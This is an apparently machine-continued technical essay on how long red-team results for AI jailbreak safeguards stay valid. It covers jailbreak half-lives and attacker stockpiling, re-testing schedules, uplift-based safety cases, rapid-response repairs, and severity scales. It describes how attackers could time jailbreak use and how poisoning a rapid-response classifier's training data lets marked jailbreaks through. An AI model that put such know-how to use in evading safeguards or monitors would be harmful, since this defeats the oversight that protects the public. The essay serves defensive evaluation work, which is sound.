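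The best delay depends heavily on the half-life. It is 30 months if the half-life is 24 months, a little over four months if it is six, and zero if it is three or less. Waiting six months instead of 13 still gives the attacker about 89% of the best value, so even a mildly impatient attacker has little reason to wait the full 13. If something like a need for money or a risk of arrest adds a further loss of 5% a month, the best delay falls from 13 months to five.

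Linear growth in value is the weakest assumption, as the essay acknowledges. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker would never use a jailbreak whose half-life was longer than the doubling time, because its expected value would keep rising while they waited. If value levelled off because today's models were already good enough for the crime in question, the attacker would have little reason to wait.

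The model also rests on the assumption that the developer patches the jailbreaks it discovers. Where developers are slow to do so, using a jailbreak does little to shorten the time it keeps working, so an attacker can use it both now and later. Checking that a saved jailbreak still works also risks exposing it, because each check passes through the developer's servers. Most people who find jailbreaks don't plan strategically when to use them. The amateurs whom Shen and colleagues followed posted theirs online. The essay describes it as reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

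Evidence from software suggests that stockpiling can be worthwhile. The quantity *h* / ln 2 is the mean life, so Ablon and Bogart's 6.9 years would imply a best delay of about six and a half years. That is hardly credible for a jailbreak, which would have to survive a dozen or more new models. Exploits bought from outsiders had a mean life of 1.4 years, which may be a closer match and implies a best delay of about a year. Ablon and Bogart advise anyone planning an operation around one flaw to think mostly in the short term. They also found that others had discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year, compared with 40% over 14 years, so a few spares may be enough.

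If the argument is even partly right, a year with no known misuse is weaker evidence of robust safeguards than it seems, because attackers may have chosen to wait. A red team's clean result is less affected, because testers are paid to reveal what they find now. The larger danger is applying a rate estimated on earlier models to a new one, since the rate will be too low if few serious criminals wanted to use the earlier models but they do want the new one.

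### Choosing a period

To set a validity period, a developer first has to decide what level of validity it needs, which depends on the harm in question, and then judge honestly how strong the original test was. It can then calculate a period from each model and use the shorter one. It should estimate the rate only from systems with similar access and safeguards, and use a cautious upper estimate instead of the central one.

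Suppose, with invented figures again, that the developer puts *v*₀ at 0.97, wants 90% validity and knows of one invalidating finding in 60 system-months. The central estimate of the rate gives a validity period of 4.5 months, and the upper estimate, at 95% confidence, gives just under one month. The cost model, with a $5,000 attacker and a halving time of six months, gives nine months. The developer should choose one month, mostly because it has so little data.

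More data would justify a longer validity period even if safeguards got no better. With ten findings in 600 system-months, the central rate is the same, but the cautious period grows from just under one month to about 2.6 months. No single company is likely to collect that much data, because it changes its systems too often. Companies that pooled their test records, including failed attacks and the dates each version was in use, could all justify longer periods than any of them can now.

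Both models apply only to a safeguard that doesn't change, so the validity period ends on the day a new classifier or retrained model goes live, even if months remain.

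## Re-testing in practice: triggers, procedures and current rules

When a test result's validity period runs out, the developer doesn't always have to repeat the whole test. Cheaper tests can check narrower points, such as whether an old fix still works. Official guidance says little about how often to run any of these tests, so developers mostly choose the test and the date themselves.

### Three levels of re-testing

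| Test | What the testers do | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Re-run stored attacks that once worked | Those old weaknesses haven't returned |
| New-method test | Try the techniques published since the last test | Those techniques don't work in the forms tried |
| Full adaptive test | Have skilled people and programs develop attacks on the current version | Attackers with similar skill, access and time would probably fail |

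In the earlier notation, a regression test measures *r*(*a*) for methods the testers already had, and a new-method test measures it for methods that have since joined *A*(*t*). Only a full adaptive test searches for the best attack available now, and even this gives only a lower bound on *M*(*t*), because the testers may miss that attack. A regression test is most informative when the safeguard fails it, since a single success with an old jailbreak shows that a fix no longer works.

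Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how well a jailbreak detector works as attacks change. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month's data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. This comes closer to a direct measurement of ageing than any of the five cases, because the detector stayed the same.

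The figures have limits. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 distinct techniques, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to users' votes on a website. They also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who did try would probably have got past it sooner.

A routine change to a safeguard should trigger at least a regression test, because retraining can undo an old repair. A newly public attack method calls for a new-method test, and so does the release of a stronger model that attackers could use to write their prompts. A new model, a redesigned classifier, a serious report from outside or the end of the set period justifies a full adaptive test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives similar reasons for new testing, including new services that let customers retrain a model and the discovery of new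 ways around safeguards.

### A schedule for an invented developer

Suppose a company called Alder sells a chatbot with classifiers against biological and cyber misuse. It adjusts the classifiers every two weeks, releases a new model every six months and has set a validity period of three months.

| Event | Test | Deadline | If the test finds a serious weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly classifier update | Regression test with 1,000 stored attacks, half of them reworded | Before the update goes live | Alder holds the update back |
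| New public method | New-method test | Ten days after publication | Alder repairs the safeguard and tests reworded versions |
| Serious report from outside | Reproduction, then a full test of the affected domain | 24 hours to reproduce, 30 days for the full test | Alder limits the affected domain to verified users |
| New model or redesigned classifier | Full test | Before release | Alder delays the release |
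| Three months since the last full test | Full test | Before the period ends | Alder withdraws its claim |

On 1 March, a researcher reports a jailbreak that works on most cyber requests. Alder reproduces it on 2 March and withdraws its clean cyber result the same day. It also tries the jailbreak on biology requests, because the biology result stands only if the jailbreak fails there. By 4 March, Alder is blocking the reported text and close variations. By 11 March, it has a broader repair, which outside testers attack in their own words. The full cyber test ends on 31 March. If no repair has held by then, only verified users keep access to cyber help.

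If every fortnightly update ended the validity period, no result would last longer than two weeks, and Alder would always be testing a version it was about to replace. Clymer and colleagues suggest a solution in their example, where the classifiers are updated during the red-team test, every 24 hours or after three successful harmful requests, whichever comes first. The result then applies to the safeguard together with its routine repairs. Alder could test its system the same way and treat small updates as part of what it tested, as long as each one follows the same procedure and passes the regression test. Larger changes would still end the validity period.

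### From red-team hours to a limit on risk

The schedule sets dates but doesn't show how much misuse Alder can tolerate while it waits for a repair. A safety case is meant to show that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to do serious harm, or that its safeguards keep users from accessing that ability. Clymer and colleagues develop the second kind of argument.

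The hypothetical developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount *T* to the expected yearly harm. The developer considers only novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers record how many they get answered and how long they spend evading the safeguards. The developer doesn't ban the red teamers' accounts, because repeated bans would interrupt their work. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red teamers' totals. The result is *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

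The developer then converts effort into risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected yearly harm is

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying each attacker. If an attacker could use *Q* answers a day from an unguarded model, then

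*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but only after spending the extra time *E*(*r*). The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

As an example with invented figures, suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack that requires 60 answers, and a person who gets all 60 succeeds one time in ten. An unguarded model supplies two useful answers a day, so the work takes 30 days. It takes 90 days if evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, and 180 days without any AI.

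| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 0.4% | 0.02 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Guarded assistant | 90 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Guarded assistant, evasion twice as fast | 60 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

If the limit is an uplift of 0.2 successful attacks a year, the developer may release the guarded assistant.

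The last row shows why the testing has to continue. If participants in a bounty programme begin to need only half a day per answer, the uplift has passed the limit even though nobody has found a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working while the model is in use, and to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as attackers would. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a continuous signal of risk. Clymer and colleagues prefer it to periodic testing, which leaves the developer to guess how the effort curve moves between tests.

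The final step is to act before the risk passes the limit, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. To check whether a month would be short enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The developer's month starts only when it notices the jailbreak. In this simulation, it would therefore have about two months to notice it, but a jailbreak that a criminal keeps private could easily stay hidden for longer.

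The simulation also makes the optimistic assumption that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs, many of them expert guesses. Cautious guesses can produce false alarms, and the argument fails for harms that take days rather than weeks, since no developer could respond in time. The argument's main value may be that it makes a developer commit to a limit and a response time in advance. Clymer and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the response before release, which would show whether the developer can realistically respond within the promised month.

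### What current guidance and rules require

The AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation have five steps, the fourth of which is to plan regular assessment. The others are to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. The institute tells developers to "regularly reassess their safeguards" because new jailbreaks can weaken them after release. Its published summary gives no interval for reassessment.

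The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to companies that sign it. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, they must assess risk at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that their safety framework is inadequate or that they aren't following it. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a cycle in which a company runs lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, makes a full assessment before putting the model on the market, monitors it afterwards and assesses the risks again before updating its report to the regulator.

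Twelve months may suit a review of a company's whole approach to risk, but it is a very long time to rely on a claim about a classifier without re-testing it. At the hypothetical rate of 0.05 invalidating findings a month, a result that was valid at the start would have only a 55% chance of still being valid a year later. The trigger points are therefore more useful than the annual deadline, if companies count a new public jailbreak method as a trigger.

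In the United States, the relevant state law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. METR (2025) published an example of a company safety framework that draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53, and warned that the example might not fully comply with either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting requirements. If a law holds a company to its own framework, a regulator can check a promise to re-test every month much more easily than a promise to re-test "regularly".

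OpenAI promised to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards continuously while the model was in use, so the automated part of the testing needs no set interval. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep checking whether its protections still worked. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper sets out the two kinds of safety case described above. An argument that a model lacks an ability needs renewing when someone finds a way to draw more capability out of the model, while an argument from safeguards needs renewing when someone finds a way past them.

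The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also surveyed current practice in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The report describes the safeguards that member companies use or are researching, along with their known limitations. It calls the field nascent, which may be why so few documents commit to a number.

### Fast repair or lasting robustness

A developer can try to make jailbreaks hard to find, or accept that people will find them and focus on fixing them quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for the second approach in *Rapid Response* after seeing new defences fail within hours of release.

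Researchers took one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers trained an input classifier on them. Averaged over three models, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the training examples had used other ciphers. Without the imitations, the average success rate across both groups was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

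Peng and colleagues wrote the altered versions in advance, so they didn't test the repair against someone who studies it and looks for a way around it. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may find one. Their approach also requires the developer to notice successful jailbreaks, and they assume the developer can do this by checking answers afterwards.

Piet and colleagues found that frequent updates work well against ordinary drift. They retrained their detector every week on its own judgements, without new human labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from about 4% to 0.3%, which matched retraining with human labels. But a detector trained on its own judgements can't learn much from an attack it misses. The researchers therefore added a separate monitor, which takes a suspicious prompt and tests whether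 it also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This monitor missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some unfamiliar kinds.

The benefit of a repair depends largely on how many attacks it blocks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this by grouping attacks into families that one repair can block. Suppose each round of searching has a chance of at least *η* of finding an attack from a family that is still open, and the repair then closes the whole family. The chance that the family remains open after *n* rounds is at most (1 − *η*)*ⁿ*. With *η* = 10%, that bound is about 0.5% after 50 rounds. If the family contains 100 equally easy-to-find prompts and each repair blocks only one, any given prompt has a 95% chance of still working after the same 50 rounds. The model uses a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't allow for new families.

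Fast repair also lets attackers target the repair process itself. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses a version of rapid response, and showed that attackers could corrupt the examples a rapid-response classifier learns from. Corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to make the classifier block up to 100% of harmless requests with a chosen feature, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a chosen marker. The second result is a particular problem for regression tests because the stored attacks don't contain the marker. The classifier could pass the test and still let through the same kinds of attack when the marker is present.

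How a developer should divide its effort between the two approaches depends partly on how long an attacker needs help. In one invented system, someone finds a serious jailbreak after 30 days on average, and the developer closes it three days later. In another, a jailbreak takes a year to find and stays open for 30 days. The first system is open to attack about 9% of the time and the second about 8%. An attacker who needs 30 days of continuous help would rarely finish on the first system but might well finish on the second. An attacker who needs a single answer can use any opening, and the first system has about 11 of them a year.

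This agrees with the conditions that Peng and colleagues set. Fast repair suits harms that need a long series of answers, when the developer learns of a jailbreak early and can update the system within days. It offers little protection if one answer can cause serious harm, or if attackers save their jailbreaks for later. In those cases, the safeguard has to block jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

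### Severity scales and the withdrawal of evidence

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four factors:

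- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. The second reason partly addresses the problem of narrow jailbreaks that together unlock a whole domain.

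The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a shared scale in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the scale's factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which correspond closely to Anthropic's four. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, a scoring system used for about two decades to rate software flaws.

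Severity scores can change without any change in the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Publication can also raise a score, because a technique that specialists keep confidential gets no points for discoverability, and a published one gets the maximum.

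For this reason, a developer shouldn't rely on a severity score alone to decide when to withdraw old evidence. Suppose specialists find a universal jailbreak after months of work and tell only the developer. Its low discoverability reduces the score, but a claim that the safeguard has no universal jailbreak is now false. The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 would probably score CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, yet it revealed a kind of task that the red team had hardly tested.

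A better rule would be to withdraw a result as soon as a confirmed finding contradicts it, whatever the score. The score could then determine how quickly the developer must repair the safeguard and how much re-testing it must do. Alder might allow 30 days for a full test at CJS-3 and require access restrictions within a day at CJS-4.

If much depends on the score, someone other than the developer should probably assign it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute the severity of findings even from established testing organisations, decide by themselves when to fix problems, and don't guarantee that they will act. A published scale would at least narrow the disputes over severity.

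### How re-testing fails

Stored attacks become less informative each time the developer trains on them. Suppose Alder has trained its classifiers on 950 of its 1,000 stored attacks, and five of the 1,000 succeed. Alder can report a success rate of 0.5%, but if all five are among the 50 it never trained on, the rate on unfamiliar attacks is 10%. Clymer and colleagues have their developer train on red-team prompts only through the normal repair process, so that the safeguard isn't fitted to the testers' habits.

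Another common mistake is to check a repair only against the technique in the report. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software, where one AI agent attacked a program and another tried to repair it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of them, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. The rounds weren't independent, because the same agents carried on from one to the next. An attacker on a commercial chatbot can't read the new classifier, so repairs to jailbreaks may last longer than these patches did.

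Clymer and colleagues suggest a stricter check for repairs. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different red teamer. The developer can then measure how long each person keeps getting harmful answers before the repairs block them. This gives a distribution of repair times instead of a single pass or fail on the reported wording.

Re-testing also fails when the testers don't have current methods. A red team can't include an attack that others are keeping secret, and even a publicly described method may be hard to reproduce, as UK AISI's automated search was. Testers can also lose interest or have a reason to go easy on the system. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for breaking safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than the others and hiring nobody who owns shares in the developer. They also propose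 giving the red team a budget to buy jailbreaks, since some attackers will buy them too.

Full tests will probably take most of any re-testing budget. Suppose, using invented prices, that a full test takes 320 hours of expert work at $200 an hour and $20,000 of computing, or $84,000 in total, while a new-method test costs $4,200 and a regression test $500. Alder would then spend $475,000 a year on four full tests, 30 new-method tests and 26 regression tests, with about 70% going to the full tests. Shortening the validity period from three months to one would raise the total to about $1.15 million. A company that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut full tests first. If it did, it would still have dozens of clean results a year, but none would come from a search for new weaknesses.

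Companies could save effort more safely by sharing the tests of new attack methods. Each new public technique has to be tried on every company's model. One organisation can do that for all of them, as FAR.AI did when it tested four companies' models under identical conditions for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. Full adaptive tests are harder to share, because the testers have to fit their attacks to each safeguard.
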